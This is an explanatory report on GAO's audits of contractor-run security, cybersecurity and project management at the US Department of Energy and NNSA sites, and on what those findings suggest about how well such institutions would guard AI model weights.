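# GAO's findings on cybersecurity and contractor-run security at the US Department of Energy, and what they imply for guarding AI model weights

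## How DOE's contractor-run sites are guarded and audited

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and the plants that build them. A partly independent agency inside the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), oversees these sites, and contractors run them day to day. Since 1990, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has listed DOE's contract management among the federal activities most exposed to fraud, waste and mismanagement. GAO has also audited the weapons sites' cybersecurity, supply chains and defenses against insiders. Its findings form a long public record of how these institutions guard secrets that foreign governments want, and they bear on how well the same institutions would guard the weights of an advanced AI model.

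Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them, the fairly short program that reads them and enough computing power can run the model, and can retrain it to drop whatever restrictions its developer built in. Copying weights leaves the original in place and working, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it can with plutonium, and the owner can never be sure of getting every copy back. The file is also easy to carry, since one trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Fences and guards still help, but any traces of a theft lie mostly in records of who read the file and what data left the network. The owner can't simply lock the weights in a vault, because they have to be in the memory of working computers whenever anyone uses the model. The closest thing DOE already protects is probably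 weapon-design data, which a spy can also copy without removing.

### Who owns the sites and who runs them

DOE calls the companies and university groups that run its sites management and operating (M&O) contractors. Federal procurement rules treat this as a special relationship in which the work is long-term or continuing and depends on a high level of expertise and on continuity of staff and operations. Around 2020, DOE spent about 90 percent of its roughly $30 billion in annual appropriations on contracts, according to GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*.

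NNSA has eight sites. Three are laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has locations in both states. GAO classes the other five as production sites: the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, the Pantex Plant in Texas, the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri, the Nevada National Security Site, and NNSA's operations at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. When GAO examined them for *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), seven contractors ran the eight sites, because one held a common contract for Pantex and Y-12. That number can change as contracts end and new operators win them.

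Laboratories such as Fermilab in Illinois and Lawrence Berkeley in California belong to DOE's Office of Science, not NNSA. Contractors run these too, and DOE-wide orders apply to them in the same way, but NNSA writes its additional rules for its own sites, and GAO's 2022 audit did not cover the science laboratories. A finding about Los Alamos therefore doesn't automatically apply to Berkeley, even though some sites outside NNSA receive NNSA funding. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) counted 13 such sites under the Office of Science and three other DOE offices.

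### How a security rule reaches a subcontractor

DOE sets its requirements through directives, which its *Directives Library* describes as the primary means of setting policy for the department and its contractors. A directive binds a contractor only after a federal official has written it into the contract. The rule that outside firms must properly protect the sensitive laboratory information they handle illustrates the long route from statute to the last supplier.

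The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires each federal agency to run a program to secure the information and systems that support its work. The White House budget office sets additional minimum requirements for these programs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the detailed standards, except those for national security systems, which are written by an interagency committee chaired by the Defense Department. DOE treats all its classified systems as national security systems.

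DOE turns this into a department-wide order, *Department of Energy Cybersecurity Program* (Order 205.1D, 2024). The order covers office computers and operational technology, the hardware and software that controls physical equipment. Under the order, DOE delegates decisions about risk to the "lowest appropriate level" and lets the heads of its component organizations tailor protections to their own missions and threats.

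NNSA also issues its own supplemental directives, using its administrator's legal authority to set agency-specific policies unless the Secretary of Energy disapproves them. The relevant one is the Baseline Cybersecurity Program. NNSA based the 2017 version on standards from NIST, the interagency committee and DOE. The September 2024 revision also requires contractors to have a documented program, approved by designated security officials, for monitoring the cybersecurity of all their subcontractors.

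The part of a DOE order addressed to the contractor is an attachment called the contractor requirements document. In the one attached to Order 205.1D, DOE makes the contractor responsible for compliance no matter who performs the work. The contractor must pass the requirements down to subcontractors "at any tier", but only "to the extent necessary" to ensure its own compliance, and how much is necessary is open to dispute. A new outside standard, such as a revised NIST guideline, must go through the contracting officer and the contractor's assurance process before the contractor has to follow it.

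The directive is then added to the contract. An earlier version of the order (DOE, 2006) describes the steps: the head of the responsible DOE office tells the contracting officer which contracts the directive affects, and the contracting officer inserts the text. The contract for Los Alamos, which Triad National Security operates, shows how long this takes. DOE's *List of Applicable Directives* (2025), an appendix to that contract, gives the date of each directive and of the contract change that added it. The contract changes in DOE (2025) and DOE (2026) supply the remaining dates.

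| Directive | Date of directive | Date of change to the Los Alamos contract | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE cybersecurity order (205.1D) | April 30, 2024 | October 1, 2024 | 5 months |
| NNSA cybersecurity directive (205.1A) | September 24, 2024 | March 20, 2025 | 6 months |
| Administrative revision of the same directive | April 3, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | 3½ months |
| DOE insider threat order (470.5A) | December 6, 2024 | January 21, 2026 | 13½ months |

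These gaps may overstate the real delay. For the insider threat order, the contract also cites a July 2025 implementation document, so the laboratory could have started work well before the formal change. But requirements already in a contract stay in force until someone amends it, even after DOE cancels the directive they came from. Two laboratories can therefore work under different versions of the same order. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* has included Order 205.1D since the contract's award. Berkeley Lab's *Crosswalk of IT and Cyber Directives and Contract Clauses*, an undated reference page and not the official record, lists the previous version.

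The last step is the subcontract. NNSA's contractors rely on thousands of subcontractors, some of which supply servers and software or help install the next generation of supercomputers. The M&O contractors, not NNSA, are directly responsible for overseeing these firms' cybersecurity. All seven contractors told GAO in 2022 that they put cybersecurity provisions in their subcontracts, but what they did after signing varied considerably.

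DOE is also revising its directives. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), published on August 13, announced that the department had updated a set of them to free scientists from outdated and duplicative requirements. It cited GAO among the reviewers who had complained of needless complexity over three decades, and it promised to keep rigorous security standards. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reported that the first phase revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in Berkeley's contract. Older audits may therefore describe duties that DOE has since rewritten, and each contract has to be updated separately.

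### Who checks the contractor

Federal staff in NNSA's field offices, near the sites, check that the contractor complies with its contract. A federal authorizing official must also approve each computer system before the contractor operates it. Some risk is allowed. The contractor manages it within limits that it works out with the federal site manager, so the contractor helps set part of the standard it is judged against.

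A contractor's pay can depend on an annual performance review. At the start of each fiscal year, NNSA writes a plan that sets out what it expects of the contractor and how it will judge the results. At the end of the year, it issues a report with a rating and, in some cases, the fee the contractor has earned. Some DOE contracts also offer extra years as a reward for good performance. NNSA does sometimes cut fees, as it did in 2014 for the company then running Los Alamos, after a badly packed waste canister exploded. But fees work best on failures that somebody notices, and a copied file is much harder to notice than an explosion.

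Contractors do most of the daily checking. Each one runs a contractor assurance system to measure its own performance and report problems. DOE's *Policy for Federal Oversight and Contractor Assurance Systems* (2016) directs federal overseers to use what these systems produce "wherever appropriate", and DOE's *Implementation of Department of Energy Oversight Policy* (2011, since amended) is the order that implements the policy. The cybersecurity order also requires these systems to give local federal staff performance metrics and "appropriate transparency". The case for relying on them is that the contractor's people know the machines and a field office could hardly inspect everything. The obvious drawback is that federal staff rely on the contractor's own reporting for much of what they know about the site, and GAO's *DOE Priority Recommendations* shows that in 2022 GAO was still waiting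 for NNSA to issue more specific guidance on using that reporting.

### How GAO works and what its labels mean

GAO is outside this structure. Its audits usually begin with a request from members of Congress or a mandate in legislation or a committee report. The 2022 audit began with both a request and a mandate. The mandate was in the classified annex to a Senate report on the fiscal year 2020 defense authorization bill.

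The auditors then need criteria to measure the agency against. For that audit, they drew on federal policy and NIST guidance to pick six basic practices that any agency should have in place to manage cybersecurity risk, such as assigning responsibilities and keeping a written plan for continuous monitoring. They collected plans, strategies and risk assessments from NNSA and the seven contractors, and used them to score each practice on a five-step scale. "Fully implemented" meant the evidence covered every element of a practice, "partially" meant it covered about half, and "not implemented" meant it covered none. They also interviewed federal officials and contractor representatives from all eight sites, and went over their first results with them to catch mistakes and ask about causes. The work ran from March 2020 to September 2022. The method GAO describes did not include trying to break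 into a network, so the scores measure how complete an organization's cybersecurity paperwork was, with interviews as a supplement.

Before publishing a report, GAO sends a draft to the agencies concerned, and it prints any formal reply. NNSA agreed with all nine recommendations in 2022; the Defense Department, which also received the draft, offered no comments. Agreement commits an agency to rather little, because GAO cannot compel it to act. For example, DOE and NNSA had generally agreed with GAO's recommendations on NNSA's financial reporting, where follow-up is unusually well documented, but 19 were still outstanding in June 2023. Two years later, two analysts independently rated the evidence and then reconciled their judgments. They found two recommendations fully implemented, nine partially implemented and eight not addressed.

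Those ratings correspond to GAO's status labels. GAO keeps a recommendation open until it accepts evidence that the agency has done what GAO asked, and then labels the recommendation "Closed – Implemented." An open recommendation may be partially addressed (GAO also writes "partially implemented") or not addressed. GAO also marks some recommendations as priorities for the personal attention of the agency's head.

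GAO's online record for *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) now lists all nine recommendations, including three priority ones, as closed and implemented. One asked NNSA's administrator to direct certain contractors to maintain a site-wide strategy for cybersecurity risk and review it every year. GAO closed it after NNSA revised its program plan and supplemental directive and issued new guidance. GAO wrote that these documents demonstrate that NNSA "has directed" the contractors to do so. This satisfies the recommendation as written, but it does not establish that each contractor now has a sound strategy or that the strategy would stop an intruder.

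### The inspector general and the Office of Enterprise Assessments

Two other bodies audit security from inside DOE. The inspector general, who is part of the department but independent of its management, tests DOE's cybersecurity every year. The Los Alamos contract includes one order on reporting fraud, waste and abuse to the inspector general and another on cooperating with the office. Outside accountants do some of the audit work. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that one audit of DOE's cybersecurity and IT governance, by the accounting firm KPMG, ended with 11 recommendations.

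The Office of Enterprise Assessments answers to DOE's leadership but counts as independent because it neither manages sites nor writes policy. Under DOE's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), an order of August 5, it evaluates both cyber and physical security. It stages mock attacks on guarded sites and may try to penetrate computer networks unannounced, with only a few "trusted agents" at the responsible offices knowing in advance. If it finds a major vulnerability, such as an unacceptable risk of espionage, it must notify the responsible manager in writing within 24 hours. It cannot order the repair, because DOE's line managers approve and track corrective actions. Disputes over findings can go as high as the Deputy Secretary.

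The same order limits what the office may examine. The office may not repeat an assessment that others have carried out in the previous 12 months or plan for the next 12, and it "shall not duplicate any effort which is subject to Contractor Assurance Systems". DOE is unlikely to have meant that last phrase literally, because the order also directs the office to evaluate the assurance systems themselves and to pursue material concerns about the adequacy of earlier reviews. A literal reading could rule out a great deal, since a contractor is supposed to monitor all of its own performance. Audits by GAO and the inspector general also count as existing coverage, so a GAO audit that only compared documents with a checklist could narrow a later appraisal that would have tested the network.

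## DOE contract management on the High-Risk List since 1990

GAO included DOE's contract management among the 14 areas on its first High-Risk List in 1990. GAO said it did so because DOE's record of inadequate management and oversight of its contractors left the department vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement. GAO has since removed 29 areas from the list, but DOE's contract management was one of five original areas still on it in the latest full update, GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025). In a report on nuclear cleanup dated August 26, GAO (2026) noted that the designation still stands.

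The list mainly draws attention to the programs on it and carries no penalty. The White House budget office must review those programs, and GAO reports on their progress about every two years. When GAO decides whether to add an area, it weighs dangers to things like public safety and national security, but it also looks for at least $1 billion at risk. DOE's budget had grown to about $50.2 billion by fiscal year 2024, and nearly all of it still goes to contractors.

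### How GAO narrowed the listing

The 1990 designation covered the whole department. In January 2009, GAO narrowed it to NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up the waste from decades of nuclear weapons production and research. Those two offices had about 60 percent of DOE's budget, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2009). Costs had risen on nine of the ten major cleanup projects GAO had reviewed, and DOE expected to need another $25 billion to $42 billion to finish them.

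GAO took the Office of Science off the list because of its progress, which seems to have been mostly in running projects. In 2008, GAO had recommended that DOE consider whether its other offices should copy the Office of Science's independent project reviews, so that more projects would meet their cost and schedule targets.

In February 2013, GAO narrowed the listing again, to major contracts and to projects costing $750 million or more. It did so to recognize DOE's better management of smaller projects, according to GAO's 2019 web page *Department of Energy's Contract and Project Management*. The change makes the ratings hard to compare over time. In 2013, DOE met three of GAO's five criteria for leaving the list, including demonstrated progress, which it met largely because of those smaller projects. Two years later, GAO found that DOE met one criterion, partially met another and did not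 meet the other three. DOE's big projects were in trouble, but the ratings probably fell partly because GAO was now judging DOE only on its hardest projects.

GAO's other complaint in 2015, which is harder to dismiss, was that DOE was in an "ongoing cycle" of announcing corrective actions, declaring them successful and then finding that it needed more. In 2008, DOE analyzed the root causes of its contract and project problems. It found, among other things, poor coordination between headquarters and the field, too little money for managing contracts, and gaps in training. It wrote a plan to correct them, and in 2011 it declared most of the root causes mitigated. But it had already identified six further barriers in 2010, and in December 2014 it showed GAO a draft report with 21 new recommendations. GAO suspected that DOE had never found the real causes.

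GAO has also renamed the area, which it called contract management in 2015, to "acquisition and program management." It still covers the same two offices. The $750 million limit appears to have lapsed, because GAO's 2025 account of the area's history mentions the 2009 narrowing but not the 2013 one, and draws on evidence about much smaller projects.

### The five criteria and DOE's ratings

To get off the list, an agency has to satisfy GAO on five points:

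- **Leadership commitment:** its leaders strongly support fixing the problem.
- **Capacity:** it has the people and resources to do so.
- **Action plan:** it has identified the root causes and effective solutions.
- **Monitoring:** it checks, with independent validation, whether the solutions work and last.
- **Demonstrated progress:** it can show results.

GAO rates a criterion as met when no significant action remains, partially met when the agency has taken some of the necessary actions, and not met when it has taken few or none. In 2015 and 2019, it published a single set of ratings for both offices. In 2025, it also rated each office separately.

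| Criterion | 2015 | 2019 | 2025: NNSA | 2025: Environmental Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Capacity | Not met | Not met | Partially met | Partially met |
| Action plan | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met | Met |
| Monitoring | Not met | Partially met | Partially met | Met |
| Demonstrated progress | Not met | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met |

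In 2025, GAO gave NNSA and Environmental Management a combined rating of one criterion met and four partially met, the same as in 2023. GAO wrote that it might be able to take Environmental Management off the list once that office had dealt with its staffing, which would leave only NNSA on it. As of January 2025, 179 recommendations in this area were open.

These ratings are coarse. Federal tax enforcement and purchasing at the Department of Veterans Affairs have the same overall score of one met and four partially met. The reasons behind NNSA's ratings are more informative. On capacity, GAO found that NNSA's contractors had generally hit their staffing targets in recent years, while NNSA's own federal workforce was still understaffed. On the action plan, it found separate initiatives with no overall plan to connect them. On monitoring, it credited NNSA with a new dashboard that tracks construction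 projects, but found too few measures to tell whether its management reforms were working.

GAO raised security once in the NNSA assessment, when discussing the action plan. It repeated an earlier recommendation that DOE's insider threat program track its actions on long-standing findings from independent reviewers. Almost everything else in the assessment concerns staffing, schedules, cost estimates and buildings.

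### Construction overruns since 2023

The newest figures on NNSA's construction are much worse than those GAO used for its 2025 ratings. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), published in February, covers 28 major projects, which NNSA expects to cost at least $100 million each and more than $30 billion in total. By June 2025, the 16 projects with approved budgets and schedules were a combined $4.8 billion over budget and 30 years behind schedule, an average delay of a little under two years. In 2023, projects at that stage were a combined $2.1 billion over budget and nine years behind schedule.

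Two buildings at the Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12 account for about 80 percent of the total overrun and 40 percent of the total delay. The facility had problems long before work on those buildings began. Between 2004 and 2012, the top of its estimated cost range rose from $1.1 billion to $6.5 billion. At one point DOE had to add $540 million because the roof needed to be 13 feet higher for the equipment to fit. The problem extends beyond this facility, since seven of the other 14 projects have exceeded, or are expected to exceed, their original budgets by more than 20 percent.

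NNSA's documents and officials often attributed the overruns to inadequate project management by the M&O contractors, or to poor work by vendors and subcontractors that the M&O contractors were supposed to oversee. They also cited higher prices for equipment and materials. The government usually pays for the overruns whatever the cause, because all of NNSA's M&O contracts are cost-reimbursement contracts, under which it repays the contractor's allowable costs.

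### NNSA's reforms and the move to delegate

NNSA has tried to fix some of this itself. In January 2022, its administrator set up a team, called the Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative, to propose reforms to how the agency and its contractors work. The team made 18 recommendations, and NNSA drew 15 reforms from its work. When GAO reviewed the effort in February 2025, NNSA counted 11 as implemented and four as ongoing.

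GAO examined six reforms affecting areas at high risk of fraud, waste or mismanagement, and compared NNSA's plan for each with GAO's list of good practices for agency reform. The plans did best on leadership attention. Most fell short on setting goals, collecting data and monitoring results, so NNSA could not reliably tell whether a reform it called implemented had solved the underlying problem. By September 2024, NNSA had also disbanded the reform teams' reporting structure without deciding who would oversee the work that followed. NNSA agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. This looks a lot like the cycle that GAO criticized in 2015, although GAO caught it earlier this time.

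DOE's leadership has meanwhile moved to reduce federal review. In March 2025, the Secretary of Energy ordered changes to the department's rules for construction projects. Under the changes, DOE could delegate more approvals for projects costing up to $300 million and would hold fewer independent reviews of projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion. GAO's *Department of Energy* (July 2026) counted 80 projects at contractor-run laboratories and sites, worth as much as $65.5 billion, and found that the changes could affect 66 of them.

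As of March 2026, the formal revision of the rules was on hold, but parts of DOE had gone ahead with changes. The Office of Science had delegated approval decisions on 20 projects at nine laboratories to the laboratories' directors, who work for the contractors. NNSA was writing guidance on how it would change its independent reviews. Officials at both expected the changes to save time and money, and they may be right, since each review takes work on both sides. GAO worried that with fewer reviews, DOE would have less reliable estimates and discover problems later. GAO cited a 2026 peer review that had helped NNSA plan for rising costs on a project in New Mexico.

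The officials planned to judge the changes through the regular performance evaluations of individual contractors. Those evaluations can't show whether the policy works across the agency, so GAO recommended that DOE and NNSA each set goals and measures for it, and both agreed. The Office of Science's position is also a little awkward. It came off the list partly because of a review process that GAO recommended to others, and its officials now see savings in holding fewer reviews.

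### Fewer federal overseers

DOE has had too few people overseeing its contractors for as long as GAO has been rating its capacity. In 2009, about 14,000 DOE employees oversaw more than 93,000 contractor employees (GAO 2009). A DOE review in 2013 found that the staff who handled contracts and financial assistance made up less than 5 percent of the department's federal workforce but administered over 90 percent of its budget. The ratio is more lopsided at NNSA, which had about 1,800 federal staff and about 59,000 contractor employees in fiscal year 2022, or roughly 33 contractor employees for each federal one. Congress bears some of the responsibility because it capped the agency's size by law. When the government's personnel office concluded in 2018 that NNSA was understaffed in every function, the number of people it recommended adding would have exceeded that cap.

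DOE lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025 through deferred resignations, retirements and other personnel actions, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). A government-wide hiring freeze lasted from January to October. The figure covers the whole department, so NNSA's field offices may have lost a larger or smaller share of their staff.

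Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026) summarizes a GAO report that found the Office of Environmental Management's staff had fallen by a third in two years, from 1,272 to 856. Of the 409 people who left in 2025, 180 held jobs that the office considered critical to its mission, in fields that included contracting, engineering and information technology. In December 2025, 59 positions especially important to safety were vacant. The personnel office has since approved 174 hires.

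The office said in 2023 that it needed 1,515 people, and it now proposes a level of 950. The lower target would reduce its shortage to about 10 percent without any hiring. GAO's rating of "partially met" for the office's capacity doesn't show whether 950 people are enough to oversee the work. GAO gave that rating in February 2025, citing a hiring surge that had brought in 320 people, but more than 320 left in the weeks before the rating and over the rest of that year. The next full update of the High-Risk List is due in 2027.

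### The July 2026 letter

GAO also writes to the Secretary of Energy about the recommendations it most wants DOE to act on. The latest letter, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), dated July 2, reports that DOE had implemented 73 percent of the recommendations GAO made to it five years earlier, compared with 77 percent government-wide. DOE is therefore somewhat slower than average, but not an outlier. The percentage counts a minor change to a form the same as a major repair to a security program.

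As of June 2026, DOE had 270 open GAO recommendations, including 24 priority recommendations, down from 30 in April 2025. Over that period, DOE implemented five priority recommendations, and GAO removed priority status from two and added one.

GAO drew the Secretary's attention to three areas: modernizing the nuclear weapons complex, reducing the cost of environmental cleanup, and managing energy security and programs. Cybersecurity appears only later in the letter, as one of several government-wide problems with direct implications for DOE. A year earlier, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) had listed eight areas, including insider threats and cybersecurity risks.

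That omission has limited significance, because GAO now names three areas instead of eight and has also dropped the headings for personnel management and worker protection. In 2025, GAO counted a revised cybersecurity policy and a revised insider threat order among the priority recommendations that DOE had implemented. But those were changes to written documents, and in December 2025 the inspector general still called cybersecurity one of the department's highest risks.

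### From cost control to security

In this listing, GAO rates how DOE manages contracts, programs and projects. The listing is not a finding that DOE guards its secrets badly, although commentators sometimes cite the department's 36 years on the High-Risk List as if it were. GAO has treated federal information security as a separate high-risk area since 1997, and later widened it to cover critical infrastructure and personal privacy. That area also scores one met and four partially met, but the score is for the government as a whole, and GAO does not score DOE or NNSA separately.

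It can still be argued that poor cost control is a warning sign for security, because the two problems share causes. A contractor that fails to supervise its construction subcontractors may not supervise its software suppliers much better. Field offices with too few people to monitor construction also have to check security and approve computer systems. DOE has a habit of declaring problems fixed without checking the results, both in its project reforms and in its insider threat program, which wasn't tracking its response to old findings. Cost overruns are also about the easiest failure to see, since they are measured in dollars and Congress complains about them. If DOE has struggled for decades with such a visible problem, there is reason to worry about how it would handle one that is harder to notice, such as the copying of a file.

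The overruns are weaker evidence of poor security than they seem, though. Much of the excess cost comes from two very unusual buildings at one site, and some comes from the price of materials. Neither has much to do with whether an intruder could get into a network at Livermore. Construction managers and network defenders are mostly different people with different budgets. A site that cut its security staff might even look better on cost for a while, despite being less well guarded. The 2012 break-in at Y-12 followed a loosening of federal oversight, so it is a better reason to worry about thin oversight than about overruns.

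A rough comparison of DOE's laboratories suggests that good cost control does not go along with good security. GAO dropped the Office of Science's laboratories from the listing in 2009 for managing projects well, yet they are probably less secure than NNSA's, which have armed guards and classified networks. The Office of Science's laboratories are built for openness and welcome outside researchers from around the world. Laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Argonne also run some of the largest supercomputers available for unclassified science, which makes them obvious places to train or run an AI model.

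## Document audits of NNSA's cybersecurity program

For its September 2022 report, GAO examined cybersecurity at the weapons sites much more directly than it does for the High-Risk List. It compared the documents of NNSA and its seven contractors with six practices expected of every agency under federal policy. For ordinary computer systems, NNSA fully met four, and all seven contractors fully met the same three. For the equipment that makes and tests weapons, NNSA fully met none. The contractors were weakest on monitoring, since none had a complete plan for checking its systems continuously. That weakness would matter for model weights because a theft would mostly show up in monitoring records.

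### Six practices in three environments

The six practices are things an organization should do to prepare for securing its individual systems:

- assign people to the main jobs in managing cybersecurity risk;
- keep a strategy for managing that risk, and review it every year;
- write cybersecurity policies and plans, and keep them current;
- assess risks across the whole organization;
- list the shared protections, such as incident handling, that individual systems can rely on;
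- keep a strategy for continuous monitoring.

GAO left out NIST's optional steps and every step that applies to a single system. An organization could therefore receive the top rating on all six practices without GAO checking how any of its computers were set up. The auditors read some cybersecurity assessments from DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments, which can test networks, but the published report gives no results from them.

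The scale had two intermediate grades besides "fully", "partially" and "not implemented". "Substantially implemented" meant the evidence covered more than half of a practice's elements but not all, and "minimally implemented" meant it covered some but fewer than half.

NNSA divides its computing into three environments. Traditional IT includes office computers, cloud systems and the supercomputers that model nuclear weapons, so AI model weights would normally be there. Operational technology includes production machinery, building controls and thousands of testing systems, many of them custom-built. Nuclear weapons IT is the computing inside a warhead or bomb, including the versions used for flight tests and training. Today's weapons contain relatively little digital technology, but NNSA plans to add more over the next two decades.

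NNSA's Office of Information Management is responsible for traditional IT and operational technology. In 2019 it handed responsibility for nuclear weapons IT to the Office of Defense Programs, which maintains and develops the weapons. GAO scored the contractors only on traditional IT, because NNSA had not yet written guidance for them on operational technology or nuclear weapons IT.

### Ratings at each site

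NNSA and all seven contractors got full marks on assessing risk and on listing shared protections. Their ratings on the other four practices, as of May 2022, varied:

| Organization | Roles | Risk strategy | Policies and plans | Monitoring strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Full | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Kansas City | Partial | Full | Full | Minimal |
| Lawrence Livermore | Substantial | Full | Full | Substantial |
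| Los Alamos | Substantial | Substantial | Full | Substantial |
| Nevada | Substantial | Full | Full | Minimal |
| Pantex and Y-12 | Full | Full | Full | Substantial |
| Sandia | Substantial | Substantial | Full | Substantial |
| Savannah River | Full | Partial | Full | Partial |

The contractor for Pantex and Y-12 did best, despite the construction overruns at Y-12.

For monitoring, GAO used NIST's list of seven elements. A strategy should address supply-chain risk, set monitoring requirements for the whole organization, and specify how often, at minimum, each protection must be checked. It should also define an approach to ongoing assessments, describe how staff will carry them out, specify which reports are due and who receives them, and have a senior official's approval.

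NNSA's own April 2021 strategy lacked four of the seven. It concentrated on individual systems and did not cover supply-chain risk, organization-wide requirements, the approach to ongoing assessments or security reporting. GAO found that NNSA had not been using NIST's latest guidance, which was more than two years old when NNSA wrote the strategy. NNSA officials blamed competing priorities and a lack of resources, saying they needed staff for existing cybersecurity matters and for responding to audits.

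Los Alamos's strategy was nearly complete. Its main gap was in how to carry out ongoing assessments, for example when software can't check a protection automatically. Sandia's strategy and the one for Pantex and Y-12 each fell short only on supply-chain risk. Livermore's fell short on supply-chain risk and organization-wide requirements. Savannah River's strategy lacked two elements, and the contractor hadn't updated it in over two years.

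Some of these gaps partly reflected where a site documented its rules. Livermore, Sandia, Savannah River, and Pantex and Y-12 all addressed supply-chain risk in their purchasing procedures. GAO marked them down because NIST guidance also calls for addressing it in the monitoring strategy. That is a fair reading of the guidance, but omitting the risk from one document is a much smaller problem than ignoring the risk of tampered hardware altogether.

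Kansas City and Nevada are harder to judge because each covered only one of the seven elements but gave GAO status reports and metrics from monitoring it was already doing. The contractors argued that these records and their existing policies together amounted to a strategy. GAO replied that monitoring does not replace a plan for what to check, how to assess it and how often. GAO seems right, at least from a federal overseer's point of view, because without a stated frequency an outsider can't easily tell whether the contractor has skipped a check. Nevada's contractor at first had no plans to write a strategy but changed its mind after reading GAO's draft.

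### What the ratings measure

The ratings for roles can differ from what is happening at a site. The federal official who approves a site's computer systems has a designated representative who manages risk from day to day. Livermore and Sandia each had someone in that job but lost marks because their cybersecurity plans did not describe the person's duties. At Savannah River the job was vacant in February 2022, yet the contractor got full marks. This is partly reasonable, because NNSA fills the job and the contractor had done its own paperwork. But someone reading only the ratings would conclude that Savannah River was better covered than Livermore.

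Savannah River did worse on its risk strategy, which dated from October 2016. Its contractor had not reviewed the strategy for more than five years, although the guidance calls for annual reviews. The contractor said that DOE's Office of Environmental Management, which managed the document, did not require them. Los Alamos and Sandia kept their strategies current but left out parts of NIST's list. Neither strategy fully covered how to assess risks, and Los Alamos's also did not fully cover how to respond to them.

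The risk assessments themselves are more informative than their perfect scores. They list what each site considered its main cybersecurity risks in 2019 or 2020:

- Kansas City listed reporting security incidents on time and following its supply-chain procedures.
- Livermore listed keeping its network divided, so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest, and paying for computers that had reached the end of their supported life.
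- Los Alamos listed scanning regularly for vulnerabilities and configuring its computers consistently.
- Nevada listed dividing its network and multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.
- Pantex and Y-12 listed recruiting and keeping skilled cybersecurity staff, and responding to incidents.
- Sandia listed insiders, natural disasters and well-funded attackers who steal information over long periods.
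- Savannah River listed putting methods in place to detect unauthorized transfers of information out of a system, and training staff to respond to spills of information.

Savannah River's entry is probably the most worrying for model weights, because a thief could copy a large file unnoticed from a system that does not detect unauthorized transfers. The contractor still got "fully implemented" on this practice, because the practice is to assess risks and keep the assessment up to date, which it had done. The lists do not show how serious each problem was, and the sites may have fixed some of them since. A site that records its weaknesses may also be better run than one that doesn't.

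GAO's method works well for checking whether duties, plans and scheduled checks exist in writing. Written records matter because a site without a plan has to work out who is in charge while an intruder is still inside, and NNSA can't easily hold a contractor to an unwritten standard. But a site with a complete plan may still leave its servers unpatched and fail to stop an intruder, and a good security team can have poor paperwork.

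### A directive seven years in revision

NNSA received a partial rating for policies and plans because its main cybersecurity directive, Supplemental Directive 205.1, was out of date. NNSA issued it in July 2017 and requires a review of each directive every three years, but by May 2022 it had not completed a review of this one. The directive did not reflect NIST's newer guidance or other changes that DOE required.

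In September 2020, NNSA had itself listed as a risk to the whole organization that contractors weren't reviewing and updating their documents as the directive required. The directive was more than three years old by then.

NNSA first expected to issue the revision by December 2020, then moved the date to mid-2021, December 2021, and June 2022. In its September 2022 reply to GAO's draft, it promised the directive by April 30, 2023. That April it moved the date to October 2023, and a month later officials told GAO that they could not give a date. NNSA issued the revision in September 2024, and the Los Alamos contract did not include it until six months later.

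Officials blamed the delay on a long internal review, comment and approval process and on personnel changes. NNSA later added that it had waited for an outside study of its cybersecurity. In March 2023, its deputy administrator also paused revisions to all NNSA guidance while the agency reconsidered how it manages contractors, which probably added to the delay. Each reason is understandable by itself, but the delay is still a problem because NNSA relies on directives to tell contractors what to do.

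The delay also held up other fixes. In its reply to GAO, NNSA linked its response on seven of the nine recommendations to the new directive. In May 2023, eight months after the audit, GAO found that NNSA had identified actions for all nine recommendations but had not fully implemented any.

The new rule might also be incomplete when it arrived. The April 2022 draft that GAO read set no deadlines for NNSA and its contractors to review their risk and monitoring strategies. NNSA had missed this kind of deadline under the old rule.

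### Operational technology in its "inception" phase

In 2022, NNSA was managing its operational technology under the rules it had written for traditional IT, an approach its officials acknowledged had weaknesses. Control engineers, rather than IT staff, often run this equipment, and some of it may lack encryption, error logs and passwords. NIST's guidance suggests compensating with other measures, such as dividing the network to isolate weak devices. Livermore and Nevada had both listed network segmentation among their top risks.

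In a data center that stores model weights, attacks on this equipment are mainly a way to disrupt operations, which depend on power and cooling. An intruder can also use a poorly protected controller to get into a network that holds more valuable things.

NNSA began a program for operational technology in the fall of 2018. Three years later, its officials told GAO that the program was still in its "inception" phase and that they had no overall plan for it. They estimated that the sites had more than 200,000 pieces of such equipment, about 46,000 of them at Kansas City.

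The program had produced two training courses and a guidebook, which officials said they updated almost monthly. NNSA had also commissioned two outside studies. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, made 13 recommendations in January 2020, and NNSA said its guidebook addressed them. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, examined five of the sites and concluded in March 2022 that NNSA did not appear to have an approach to securing this equipment across all its sites. It also cited evidence that the Office of Information Management might be severely understaffed.

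Officials told GAO that they did not have enough resources, but they had never written the business case that agencies typically use to ask for them. NNSA's budget request for fiscal year 2023 included training, technical tools and one more employee, which was only some of what officials had identified as needed. For the next year they hoped to hire two more people and inventory the equipment, but they expected a cut instead. These numbers understate the total effort because contractors would do much of the work at the sites, but they still look very small for 200,000 devices.

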